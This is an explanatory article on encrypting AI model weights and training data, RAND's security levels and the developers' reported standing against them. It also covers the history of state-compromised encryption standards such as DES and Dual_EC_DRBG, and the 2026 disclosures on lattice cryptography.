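# Security assumptions behind the encryption of AI model weights and training data

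## What AI developers encrypt and what the encryption assumes

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the secret key. Companies that develop large AI models encrypt the files that hold a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), their training data, and the connections that carry both to cloud providers, outside evaluators and other partners. The protection depends on what cryptographers call security assumptions, such as that no attacker has the key or knows of a weakness in the cipher. When an assumption fails, the ciphertext usually looks the same as before, so the owner may not notice for years.

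The weights attract the most concern. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why. Training a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its time, takes enormous amounts of computation, data and engineering. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the finished weights skips all of that. The thief needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the architecture, the structure the weights fit into. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and could then use the model without the developer's monitoring or usage restrictions.

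Weights also suit encryption better than most of what an AI company wants to keep secret, because they are a discrete set of files that the company can gather on a few guarded servers. The know-how behind a model is much harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Training data falls somewhere in between. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so encryption mainly protects the part that nobody else has.

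### The cryptography in brief

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. The standard cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. If a developer encrypts a two-terabyte file of weights with AES under a 256-bit (32-byte) key, thieves who copy the encrypted file cannot use it unless they also obtain the key. The developer still has to keep the key secret, but it is about sixty billion times smaller than the file.

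Public-key cryptography lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. Each party keeps a private key and can show its public key to anyone. In a toy example, with numbers far too small to be safe, two data centres openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. The first picks a secret exponent, 3, divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The second picks 4, divides 5⁴ by 23 and sends the remainder, which is also 4. The first then raises the 4 it received to the power 3, and the second raises the 10 it received to the power 4. When they divide their results by 23, both get a remainder of 18, which neither has sent. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 10 and 4, but needs one of the secret exponents to calculate 18.

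With numbers this small, an eavesdropper can try them all. Real systems mostly do the same thing with points on an elliptic curve, usually P-256 or Curve25519, where the secret is a number of about 256 bits. The two sides then derive an AES key from the shared result and use it to encrypt the data, because public-key methods are much too slow for terabytes.

Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which authenticate a file but do not hide its contents. Before sending a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The receiving data centre checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changed even one weight in transit, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the file, provided the receiver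 already has the right public key.

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits of security, where *n* bits means that the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. AES with a 128-bit key has about 128 bits of security, since an attacker can do little better than try the keys one after another. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years. The elliptic curve P-256 uses 256-bit keys, but the textbook estimate of its security is also 128 bits, because the number of steps needed to attack it is only about the square root of the number of possible keys. Each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so if a new attack reduced a scheme's security from 128 bits to 80, the same machine would finish in two weeks.

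The word "known" in that definition matters because the number reflects what researchers have published, and an attacker with an unpublished method faces a smaller one. That limitation became somewhat more urgent in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah.

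An attacker can also steal encrypted data before having a method to decrypt it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". For example, a foreign intelligence service could tap a fibre line in 2026 and store the encrypted transfer of a checkpoint, together with the public-key messages that opened the connection. If it learned in 2031 how to compute private keys from public ones, it could use those messages to work out the AES key and decrypt the whole recording. Any upgrades the developer made in the meantime wouldn't help, because the attacker would already have the recording. According to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material to decrypt later. The harm from delayed decryption depends on the data. Five-year-old weights may have lost most of their commercial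 value, but a medical record in a training set would still be sensitive.

### One checkpoint, from training to use

Developers publish little about how they store weights, so this section describes the usual arrangement in large commercial clouds rather than any one company's practice.

During training, the weights sit in the memory of accelerators, the chips that do a neural network's arithmetic. They are unencrypted there because the chips have to change them at every step. The training run periodically saves a checkpoint so that a crash wipes out hours of work instead of months. Each machine sends its part of the model to a storage service, which encrypts the part under a data key, a symmetric key made for that file, and writes the ciphertext to disk. The service then encrypts the data keys under a wrapping key, so that only a few keys need the strongest protection. The wrapping key typically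 stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them.

When a storage service decrypts files for anyone with permission, encryption protects the data from people who bypass the service, such as a burglar who steals the disks and gets only ciphertext. It does not protect model weights from an intruder who has taken over an authorised engineer's account, because the service will decrypt the file when that account requests it.

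Next the developer copies the checkpoint to a second data centre. The storage service at the first site decrypts it. The two sites agree on a fresh key by public-key methods, and the first sends the data over an encrypted connection. The second site decrypts the data and encrypts it again under its own data keys. The weights are briefly unencrypted in server memory at both sites. The developer can avoid this by sending the stored ciphertext as it is and the keys separately, but then the security of the whole model depends on how the developer sends the keys.

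When the second site belongs to a cloud provider, the developer follows the same steps on someone else's machines. The provider's staff run the hardware, the software layer beneath the developer's own programs, and often the key service as well. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a company's weight security is at most as good as that of its compute providers. This seems right wherever the provider can reach plain weights. The argument is weaker for stored copies if the developer keeps the wrapping keys itself, but not for a model that is running. If outside parties only need to use a model, it is simpler never to give them the files. In a statement in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI described giving third parties access to its most capable models through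 an API, which takes in requests and returns the model's answers, so that the weights stay under control.

In the last step, loading, the serving machines fetch the ciphertext, obtain the data keys, decrypt the weights, and put them in the accelerators' memory. An accelerator cannot do useful arithmetic on AES-encrypted weights, and methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for models of this size. The weights therefore stay readable in memory for as long as the model serves customers, unless the developer uses confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts memory in hardware and is meant to shut out even the machine's operator. A commercial model serves customers around the clock, and RAND lists this need for constant availability as one limit on how far a developer can isolate its systems.

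### What has to be true

The checkpoint stays confidential along this route only if six things hold.

1. The keys stay secret. Anyone who has the data keys, or can get the HSM to unwrap them, needs only the ciphertext to have the model. The developer trusts its own administrators here, the maker of the HSM and, where a cloud provider runs the key service, the provider.

2. The random numbers behind the keys are unpredictable. If a generator has only 32 bits of real unpredictability, the 256-bit key it produces is one of about four billion, and an ordinary computer can try them all in minutes. This puts trust in the people who designed the generator and in the makers of the chip and operating system that feed it.

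3. The implementation is correct. AES may be sound on paper while a particular software library uses a value twice that it should use once, or gives the key away through small differences in timing. The developer relies on the library's programmers, on whoever builds and distributes the finished software, and on the processor's designers.

4. The party at the other end is the intended one. An encrypted connection to an impostor delivers the weights to the impostor and keeps everyone else out. Most of the trust goes to certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for which public key belongs to which name, and to the partner's staff, who have to guard the matching private key.

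5. Nobody can read the memory of the machines that run the model. Storage and network encryption do nothing at this point. What counts is the operating system, the software that keeps one cloud customer apart from another, the chip maker, and everybody with physical access to the building.

6. The standard is sound, meaning that neither the algorithm nor the constants written into it have a weakness that the attacker knows. Hardly any developer can check this for itself. It depends on NIST and similar bodies, on the academic cryptographers who have tried to break the scheme, and on no state having planted a flaw or found one and kept quiet.

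These failures differ in how much they expose. An attacker who breaks public-key key agreement can decrypt recorded transfers, but not a stored file protected only by symmetric keys, unless those keys were sent over a connection the attacker recorded. An attacker who can read a machine's memory can see whatever is running on that machine. A predictable random number generator can be worse than either, because it may generate both data keys and connection keys.

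### Going around the cipher

A thief would ordinarily not attack the sixth assumption, because trying 2¹²⁸ keys is hopeless and a convincing email to an employee costs almost nothing. RAND's 2024 study lists 38 distinct ways to get at model weights, in nine categories, ranging from basic social engineering to a military takeover. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary, gives the first two categories as running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. The first covers both flaws that already have a patch and "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about. Either category of attack can give the thief the access of an authorised engineer, for whom the storage service decrypts the weights.

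RAND estimated that an amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software a model runs on, compared with more than 80 per cent for the most sophisticated and best-resourced state. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion, not measured success rates. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and most of them commented on only a minority of the attacks. The list of attacks is better supported, because RAND looked for evidence that someone had carried out each one against a real system. It made exceptions only for attacks that most of the commenting experts thought were emerging but likely, or that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

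The public record of leaks is limited. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. As far as is publicly known, neither leak involved breaking a cipher; the files got out from among people who had received them legitimately. A more recent incident involved access to models but not their weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that month, says that in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a kind of password for programs. The key let them use several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of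 learning of it.

In one control, RAND tells companies to encrypt the weights and restrict access to authorised staff. The next control limits access by role and privilege. Encryption is worth little without these limits on access. The priorities in RAND's 2024 study were also mostly about access: keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with authorisation, hardening the interfaces through which weights could leak, and running insider threat programmes.

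Frontier weights run to terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave a system makes them harder to steal. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes such limits on the systems that hold its weights. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, but more than eighteen days at ten megabits per second, which gives defenders time to notice. These limits don't protect the encryption key, which is only 32 bytes. Thieves who already have the ciphertext, from a stolen backup or a recorded transfer, need to smuggle out only the key.

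### Five security levels, and where the developers stood

RAND sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill and drew up a set of security measures, or security level, to match each.

| Security level | Attacker that the level should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who go after easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers |
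| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The categories are thresholds on a continuum, and RAND presented the levels as guidelines, not a compliance regime. The highest levels call for isolating the weights from outside networks and for some measures that were not yet feasible in 2024. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) gives a detailed specification for the middle of the scale. It lists 262 controls, adapted from a NIST catalogue, that address 31 attack vectors RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could put them in place step by step within six to twelve months.

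In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, whose account Daily Sabah carried, could not verify the rating. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", in remarks that Gupta quotes. She also said they were well short of the security needed against a state like China. In her view, reaching that level would mean isolating systems from external networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow the companies' research. Newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek account of the story, notes that the rating is a judgement of resilience, not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

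According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI replied that model security is among its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI. That neither confirms nor contradicts the rating, so the public evidence about OpenAI consists of the two anonymous sources and Rosen. There is more evidence about Anthropic, because the company has conceded much of the point itself.

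Anthropic protects its model weights under its AI Safety Level 3 standard (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's scale despite the shared number. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes these protections as built to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown flaws. Anthropic concedes in the report that it does not meet the higher standard of stopping those attackers too, and says it believes no other frontier developer does either. An earlier version of its policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, already covered state programmes only where they used broad, untargeted techniques. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders from "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones to all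 sophisticated or state-compromised ones.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder because new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies in quality, and because attackers' tools improve faster than defences do. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as the company makes it more difficult to misuse or imitate its models through ordinary accounts.

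The commentary lists ten controls that Anthropic has in place for the weights. They include the limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for any access, a rule that only approved programs can run, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and physical login keys for staff. Encryption is not among the ten, though Anthropic may still encrypt its weights. The controls make sense for a company whose most likely thief has a valid login. The public version of the report omits caveats on six of the controls and doesn't identify which six.

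## How a state can compromise an encryption standard

AI developers have to trust the people who write encryption standards, and a state that wants to read other people's encrypted data can exploit that trust in four ways. It can plant a weakness in an algorithm's design, press for keys short enough for its own computers to find by trying every possibility, supply constants without explaining where they came from, or discover an attack and keep it secret.

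These methods differ in whom they help. A short key helps every attacker with enough computing power, while a planted weakness can be designed so that only the state can exploit it. Anyone else who discovers an attack that a state has kept secret can use it too. There is good public evidence of short keys, secret attacks and at least one planted weakness. It is still disputed whether unexplained constants have ever weakened an otherwise sound design.

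### DES: a shorter key and stronger tables

In 1973 the agency now called NIST asked for proposals for a cipher to protect the US government's sensitive but unclassified data. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) recounts that the agency had no cryptographers on staff, so the NSA evaluated the submissions. A modified IBM design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and manufacturers built it into equipment that industry and some foreign governments used.

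IBM wanted a 64-bit key for DES, but the standard ended up with a 56-bit key. Decades later an internal NSA history confirmed that the agency had pressed for the shorter key. Removing eight bits cut the attacker's work by a factor of 256. In 1997 a project that linked thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two partners spent $250,000 on a machine that found one in 56 hours. At the same speed, a search for a 64-bit key would have taken about twenty months.

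The NSA's other influence on DES strengthened the cipher. DES uses eight fixed tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four others. Neither IBM nor the NSA explained how they had chosen the entries, and critics feared a back door. Around 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. In this method, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out key bits from how the difference spreads through the cipher. The method broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it well.

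Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, explained in 1994 why the cipher resisted differential cryptanalysis. IBM had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack. Biham and Shamir's results support his account, since randomly chosen S-boxes would have been much weaker against it. The state had therefore helped to protect DES against a little-known attack while weakening it against ordinary key search.

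DES is also the best documented case of an attack technique being kept secret. For about sixteen years, designers outside the small group that knew about differential cryptanalysis built ciphers with no deliberate defence against it. Other cryptographic discoveries have stayed secret for longer. Kostyuk and Landau note that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented forms of public-key encryption in the early 1970s and did not disclose this until 1997.

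### How the Dual_EC_DRBG back door works

Planting a weakness in an algorithm takes more skill than shortening its key, because the algorithm has to look sound to outside experts. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a pseudorandom number generator that NIST standardised in June 2006. Such a generator turns a small amount of physical randomness, such as the timing of keystrokes, into all the random-looking bits a computer needs for its keys. The generator has a secret internal state, and anyone who learns it can calculate every later output.

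In Dual EC the state is a 256-bit number, *s*. The standard also fixes two public points, *P* and *Q*, on the elliptic curve P-256. Adding *P* to itself *s* times gives another point on the curve, *sP*, and *x(sP)* means the horizontal coordinate of that point. Computing *sP* from *s* is quick, but no published method gets from *sP* back to *s* in any practical time. Each round has two steps:

1. The generator replaces its state *s* with *s′ = x(sP)*.
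2. It computes *x(s′Q)*, drops the top 16 bits and outputs the remaining 30 bytes.

There is always some number *d* for which *P = dQ*. Nobody can work it out from the two points, but a designer can choose *d* first and derive the points from it. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how someone who knows *d* can predict the generator after seeing a single 30-byte output:

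1. The attacker tries all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values of the missing 16 bits. Each gives a candidate for the full coordinate, and the equation of the curve gives the matching point, *R*. About half the candidates drop out because no point on the curve has that coordinate.
2. For the right candidate, *R = s′Q*. Multiplying by *d* gives *dR = d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P*.
3. The horizontal coordinate of that point, *x(s′P)*, is the generator's next state.
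4. The attacker computes the next output from this state and compares it with whatever else the victim has sent. Wrong candidates fail the comparison.

From then on, the attacker can compute the same outputs as the victim's generator. Earlier outputs stay safe because recovering a previous state would still require computing *s* from *sP*.

The attack uses the key agreement from the earlier example of the two data centres, with the generator in place of one of them. If 5 stands for *Q* and 3 for *d*, then *P* is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. If the state is 4, the output is the remainder of 5⁴, which is 4, and the next state is the remainder of 10⁴, which is 18. Someone who sees the output and knows *d* can also get 18 by taking the remainder of 4³. The constants in the standard are in effect a public key, and anyone who has the private key *d* can use a generator's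 output to compute its next state.

The attack takes little computation because Dual EC drops so few bits. If it dropped 128, the attacker would have to try 2¹²⁸ candidates.

### From the first drafts to the Snowden documents

The NSA designed Dual EC, although NIST did not mention this in the documents it published at the time. The agency first had it standardised through two bodies where few academics would see it. Membership of ANSI, the American standards institute, is expensive, and only national standards bodies can join ISO, the international one. In 2003 ISO already had a draft standard on random numbers, which 19 of the 24 voting countries approved. The American delegation objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO published a standard containing the algorithm in 2005.

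John Kelsey of NIST, who co-wrote the American standard, asked in October 2004 where *Q* had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. *Q* could also have been generated so that the private key would be very hard for anyone to know, but Johnson wrote that "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered. NIST eventually added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised them not to, and only products that used the NSA's points could get government certification.

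Outside cryptographers found problems early. In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology showed that the output was measurably biased. Two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his attack in May, but NIST still approved the standard in June. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft announced at a conference that whoever had chosen *P* and *Q* could have a back door. Two inventors at the Canadian company Certicom had found the same thing by January 2005 and applied for patents on both using the back door and avoiding it. Their application was online from July 2006 but went largely unnoticed until December 2013.

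NIST kept the algorithm and told the security writer Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the secret numbers. A revision in March 2007 had made the back door more reliable. In the original version, a program could mix extra input into the state before each request. If the attacker had seen only 30 bytes of output, this broke the link between that output and the next state. The revision restored the link by updating the state again at the end of each request, before any new input arrived. Officially, the change was meant to limit the damage if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have done this better without repairing the back door.

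In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described Bullrun, the NSA's programme for defeating encryption, and a related effort called the SIGINT Enabling Project. They listed the agency's aims, which included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards. According to the New York Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness found in 2007, and one memo described the push for international adoption of the standard as "a challenge in finesse".

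By then most cryptographers thought Dual EC had been abandoned, but dozens of commercial software libraries offered it. It was the default generator in BSAFE, a widely used library from RSA Security. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default. Neither the NSA nor RSA had officially confirmed the payment, according to ITPro's *Ex-NSA director*.

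Nobody has published *d*, so there is no direct proof that the NSA had it. Richard George, a mathematician who worked at the agency for 41 years, denied that it had ever tried to put a back door in a NIST algorithm. He said in Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency’s cryptography ‘back door’, say scientists* that the values were random and that the NSA did not know how they were related. Randomness would clear the agency only if nobody kept the private key, since a person who picks a key at random still knows it. The NSA could have removed the doubt by letting NIST generate *Q* openly. Its refusal, the leaked memos and the reported payment are strong circumstantial evidence that it intended to use the back door.

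Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former research director, conceded in a letter published by the American Mathematical Society that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual EC as soon as researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor. He called its failure to do so "regrettable".

### What it cost to attack real connections

An attacker who knows *d* still needs to see some of the generator's raw output. In 2014, Stephen Checkoway and colleagues tested whether this was possible in TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic and many other connections. When a TLS connection opens, the server sends some random values unencrypted, then uses the same generator to produce the secret exponent that determines the encryption key. The researchers did not have the real *d*, so they replaced the constants in four software libraries with a pair whose *d* they knew. Bernstein and colleagues, who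 were on the team, give the worst-case attack times on a cluster of 16 processors.

| Library and situation | Time to recover the generator's state |
|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE, C version | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE, Java version | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections observed | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection observed | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL with a bug fixed, extra input known | About 1 second |
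| OpenSSL with a bug fixed, only the exact microsecond unknown | 83 minutes |

The attacker's work depends mostly on how many consecutive bytes each library reveals. The C version of BSAFE exposed 30 bytes, which left 16 bits to guess, while the Java version exposed only 28, which left 32. OpenSSL also mixed in extra input, and each unknown bit of that input doubled the work. The original OpenSSL code failed its own self-test with Dual EC enabled, so probably nobody used Dual EC in OpenSSL. With about 1,000 processors, most of the attacks would take less than a minute.

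An NSA employee, Margaret Salter, also co-wrote a 2008 proposal to lengthen the random values that TLS sends unencrypted. The change would have reduced the attack from about 2³¹ steps to 2¹⁵ in the typical case. Bernstein and colleagues found no convincing security reason for it. The proposal never became a standard, though BSAFE supported it as an option.

The attack works equally well on connections recorded years earlier, even if AES itself is sound. The recovered state also reveals the keys for later connections to the same server. With some signature methods, it also reveals the server's private identity key, which lets the attacker impersonate the server.

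### Juniper: someone else changes the lock

Even if only the state that plants a back door has the secret number needed to use it, an intruder can take the back door over by changing the algorithm's constants. This happened to the American network equipment maker Juniper. Its NetScreen devices, which organisations use to encrypt traffic between their sites, relied on Dual EC, apparently because the US Defense Department wanted it. In 2012 intruders changed the algorithm's constants in the devices' operating system. Juniper announced the compromise in December 2015.

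Someone who replaces *Q* with a point of their own can know the matching *d*. The product already contained the machinery for the back door, so the intruders only had to swap one constant for another that looked just as random. They did not need to add suspicious new code or find the original secret. Kostyuk and Landau conclude that China could then listen to the encrypted traffic. The attribution comes from a 2021 Bloomberg report that linked the intruders to a Chinese government hacking group, but their identity has not been publicly proven.

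### The unexplained seeds of the NIST curves

After the Snowden documents, some cryptographers began to distrust other constants from the NSA, including those that define P-256. Their suspicion concerns how the agency generated the curves in the 1990s. Mathematicians had found that some special elliptic curves were weak, so an ANSI committee asked for curves chosen at random to avoid other weak classes that nobody had discovered yet. The NSA took a starting value called a seed, ran it through a hash function (which scrambles its input irreversibly) and used the result to define a curve. NIST recommended fifteen curves from this work in 1997.

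Anyone can check that the P-256 curve follows from its published seed. But the seed is a string of random-looking digits, and the NSA has never explained where it came from. In principle, the agency could have tried one seed after another until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

The NSA could have done this only if it knew in the 1990s of a class of weak curves that researchers outside the agency have still not found. Weak curves would also have to be neither too rare nor too common. If one curve in a trillion were weak, the agency would have needed to try about a trillion seeds, which is conceivable if each test was quick. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰ were weak, no search would have found one. If one in a hundred were weak, many curves that other people chose at random would be weak too, and someone would probably have noticed.

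The cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes defended the curves in 2016, with arguments that Kostyuk and Landau largely accept. They pointed out that the generation process was public and that the people who ran it came from the NSA's defensive side, which at the time pushed hard for secure products. They also noted that nobody had found a weakness in the curves, and Kostyuk and Landau wrote in 2022 that this was still the case. The public process proves less than it seems to, because the public can check how a curve was derived from its seed but not how the seed was chosen. The lack of any known weakness is better evidence, because P-256 has been an attractive target for decades.

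In December 2026, however, after the NSA warned about discoveries by AI companies, Google and Mozilla announced that they were phasing out web certificates that use P-256, according to UNN's *Google and Mozilla are abandoning the cryptographic standard following an NSA warning*. Menezes was among the experts who thought P-256 might be the algorithm at risk. But neither browser maker described a weakness, and some evidence suggests that the seeds are not the problem. According to HeadTopics' *NSAによる耐量子暗号への移行勧告は一体何を意味するのか？*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reads the NSA's guidance as singling out both P-256 and Ed25519, a signature method related to Curve25519. P-384, a larger curve from the same NSA process, remains an acceptable fallback.

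If the NSA had tampered with the seeds, P-384 would be as suspect as P-256, but Ed25519 would not be, because it has no NSA seed. The NSA's guidance recommends P-384, so it fits a problem with curves of about 256 bits better than it fits tampered seeds. A determined sceptic could reply that the NSA would also recommend P-384 if it had a back door in it.

### NIST's reforms and the return of trust

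Five days after the first newspaper reports in September 2013, NIST reopened Dual EC for public comment. That month it also advised against using the algorithm, and in April 2014 it removed the algorithm from the standard. A panel of seven outside experts then examined what had gone wrong. Several members thought NIST had been too trusting of the NSA. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote that NIST should at least have demanded evidence that the constants were random. Donna Dodson, NIST's chief cybersecurity adviser, told Physics World that the agency had asked whether the algorithm had a back door, when it should have asked whether it could have one.

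NIST changed its rules in response. It would accept contributions to a standard only in writing, to record who had asked for each change. If the NSA helped to design an algorithm, NIST would name the agency as a designer, though it might have to withhold the names of individual employees. NIST also committed to giving everyone affected essential information throughout the process. It had only four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC, and by 2019 it had more than three times as many. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, so the NSA can still influence standards, though the reforms make its influence easier to see.

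Kostyuk and Landau find that NIST largely regained the trust of cryptographers. Its call for post-quantum algorithms, meant to resist quantum computers, drew 82 submissions from 25 countries on six continents. Their interviewees attributed the recovery to NIST's candour about its failure and the goodwill from its earlier open competitions. Daniel Bernstein, who co-wrote the history of Dual EC and designed Curve25519, remained sceptical, but Kostyuk and Landau describe him as largely an outlier.

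The number of submissions is weaker evidence of trust in NIST than it looks. One senior cryptographer told Kostyuk and Landau that an algorithm NIST chooses is used all over the world, which is a good reason to take part even without trusting the agency. There was also no obvious alternative to NIST. Other countries distrust Chinese and Russian standards because of state surveillance there, and Europe has the experts but never gave an institution the mandate and money to set standards.

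### Testing a standard before relying on it

An AI developer can at least look into how a standard was developed. An open competition is a good sign, because rival teams have reason to find each other's mistakes. NIST ran one to choose AES. It received fifteen full submissions, only one from an entirely American team, and researchers published their attacks on the candidates. Two Belgians won, and the NSA did not enter. NIST held no such contest for Dual EC, and gave the public six and a half weeks to comment on the draft.

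The developer should also ask whether an outsider can derive every constant from a stated rule. The substitution table in AES follows from a short formula, and Bernstein chose the constants of Curve25519 by published criteria for speed and security. An outsider cannot derive the points in Dual EC or the seed of P-256 this way, so the developer has to trust whoever chose them. That does not prove that either standard is weak, as the DES S-boxes show.

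Independent cryptanalysis helps only if users act on it. By the end of 2007, anyone could have learned from the research literature that Dual EC was biased and slow, and that it might have a back door. Companies kept shipping it for years because it was in the standard. Government certification made the problem worse by requiring the suspect constants. Developers should therefore read the published attacks on an algorithm as well as its certificate.

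Adoption by states that distrust each other is a further good sign, provided that they actually use the algorithm. ISO's approval of Dual EC was weak evidence because the American delegation had supplied the text. It is stronger evidence when a government protects its own secrets with an algorithm that foreigners designed, as the United States did when the NSA approved AES for classified data in 2003. A state's decision to stop recommending an algorithm can also be informative. The NSA dropped P-256 from its list of recommended algorithms in 2015 and cited progress in quantum computing, though some observers suspected that it knew of a weakness.

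None of these tests would reliably expose an attack that a state had discovered and kept secret. DES had been a public standard for over a decade before anyone outside the small group that already knew about differential cryptanalysis published it. The practical defence is to avoid relying on one kind of mathematics, for example by combining two key-agreement methods so that an attacker has to break both.

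## The weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026

States held the unpublished attacks described so far. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they too had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Many readers mistook two separate disclosures for one. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, including an attack that is far too slow to use. On 2 December, the NSA warned that AI companies had made other discoveries, still unpublished, that affect encryption in use today.

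### Anthropic's lattice papers

Lattice cryptography hides a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, and someone publishes 3*x* + 5*y* = 14 and 2*x* + 7*y* = 17. The true results are 13 and 16, so each equation is off by 1. Exact equations would be easy to solve. But when the equations contain errors, have hundreds of unknowns and keep only the remainders after division by a fixed number, no published method recovers the secret in a practical amount of time. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors. It amounts to finding the point nearest to a given one in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions.

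Fully random equations with 512 unknowns need a 512-by-512 table of coefficients, or more than 260,000 numbers. The ML-KEM standard for key agreement and the ML-DSA standard for signatures use structured lattices to shrink the table. The smallest version of ML-KEM splits it into four blocks of 256 by 256. The other rows in each block are shifted copies of the first with some signs changed, so four rows of 256 numbers, or 1,024 in total, are enough. This structure makes the standards fast, but attackers can also try to exploit it.

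Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. The company sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Several of those cryptographers joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel that formed as rumours of broken encryption spread. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the panel had 21 members from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as *n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*), leaving out less important factors. Here *n* is the size of a block, *k* is the number of blocks along each side of the table, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*.

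For a fixed *k*, this growth is "quasi-polynomial", much slower than exponential. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 doubles the exponent of an exponential attack, but raises *n*^(log *n*) only from 2^64 to 2^81. Larger blocks would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

The formula is misleading without its constants at the sizes in use. With *n* = 256 and base-2 logarithms, *n*^(log *n*) comes to 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded attacker could manage on ordinary computers. CIRG used AI models to help estimate how many operations the attack actually needs. It found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, under assumptions that favour the attacker. Since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equals 256¹²⁵, the exponent on 256 must be well over 125, compared with 8 in the formula without constants. Older attacks on the standards need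 far fewer operations, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

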